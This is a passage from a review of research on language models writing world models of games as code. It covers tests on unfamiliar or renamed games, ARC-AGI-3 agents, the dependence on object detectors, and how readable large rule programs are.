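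Renaming objects can itself confuse a model, however. When *Lomekwi* (2026) gave Claude Opus objects with made-up names such as "mifkand", the model invented a fantasy game around them, with imaginary rules and fake victory messages. Random strings were hard to handle reliably, and single letters worked best. A drop in performance after renaming could therefore come from losing the knowledge associated with the original names or from confusing new ones.

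Another approach is to use an environment that contradicts what the language model already knows. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) uses one called Mars, where trees may yield iron and stone may yield coal. A language model that relies on memory will predict that a tree yields wood, and has to correct itself from experience.

Researchers can also use newly invented games, which the language model can't have encountered. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used four games they had invented and six existing ones. A planner using programs written by a language model matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games. But the language model received the written rules as well as examples of play, so this tests its ability to turn rules into code more than its ability to discover them.

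The best evidence that language models can discover rules comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that players have to work out for themselves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against everything observed so far, simplifies it and then plans with it. The agent got no game-specific information. It fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with the earlier GPT-5.4. Language models can therefore write useful world models for games they haven't read about. However, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the public games are an easier demonstration set. ARC-AGI-3's designers reserve other games for judging generalisation. Rodionov's agent could also describe a game in any terms, so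 its success is evidence for world models written as code, but not specifically for object-centric ones.

The two language models used in PoE-World and OCM are much older and weaker than GPT-5.5, so the methods' scores probably understate what they could do now. Newer models have probably also been trained on more material about well-known games, which makes tests on unfamiliar games more necessary.

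### Where the object list comes from

Every Atari result here depends on OCAtari to detect objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found it too unreliable and had to repair it by hand for each game, so they tested only two games. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching, much as Diuk and colleagues wrote the relations for Taxi. OCM doesn't need to detect objects because its environments are text, and the descriptions already name objects such as the cup and the fridge.

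Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Life to Learn* that such lists exist for Atari only because other researchers built them. For their own tests, they had to rebuild Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, to output its full state as structured text. Their system learned from a single life in the game. The language model's prior knowledge covered general features of survival games, such as enemies and crafting, but not Crafter's particular rules.

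Some work reduces the dependence on a ready-made list of objects. Dong and colleagues extracted walls and platforms from screenshots when the console's memory didn't contain them. Andreoni and colleagues' network learned to recognise objects without a label for each one, but it needed the complete rules of the game. PoE-World does the reverse, learning rules from a given list of objects. Rodionov's agent had neither a list of objects nor rules for any particular game, so it comes closest to solving the problem, though its games are visually far simpler than a kitchen or a street.

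### Reading four thousand lines

The conveyor-belt program takes a few seconds to read, and anyone who knows the game can check it. More than 4,000 lines of such programs are much harder to understand, partly because there are so many and partly because of how they combine.

In the worked example, the stand-still program is wrong on a conveyor belt, but the model still gives the right answer with a probability of 0.88. A reader therefore can't judge whether a prediction is correct by checking a single rule. They would have to collect every program that affects the player's horizontal velocity, check which conditions hold, and multiply the results using the weights. A person can't do this for a whole game, so the model is not simulatable in Glanois and colleagues' terms, even though its individual rules are readable.

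Each law in OneLife, Khan and colleagues' system, has an explicit condition and covers only a few attributes. A law whose condition is false takes no part in the prediction, so someone who wants to know why a zombie moved can ignore all the laws about crafting. This separation also improved the predictions. When the model had to pick the true next state from seven to eleven candidates, it ranked the right one first 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent using PoE-World's method of fitting weights and 8.5 per cent by chance. It was still wrong about four times out of five, so clearly separated laws can still describe the game poorly.

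Dong and colleagues' single program sets which rule takes priority when several apply, so a reader can follow it from top to bottom without doing any multiplication. OCM has an index, but its collection of classes kept growing throughout the tests. Its class for pink terracotta covers only one colour. If OCM writes another for blue, the number of rules will grow with the number of items. A single class for all dyed terracotta would be shorter and would apply to new colours, if all the colours behave alike.

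OCM's automatic check confirms only that the code runs, so code with a wrong recipe can pass. Checking predictions against recorded play is stricter, but it depends on what was recorded. In Pong, PoE-World and WorldCoder predicted random play about equally well, because a random player rarely hits the ball and so rarely tests the rule for a bounce.
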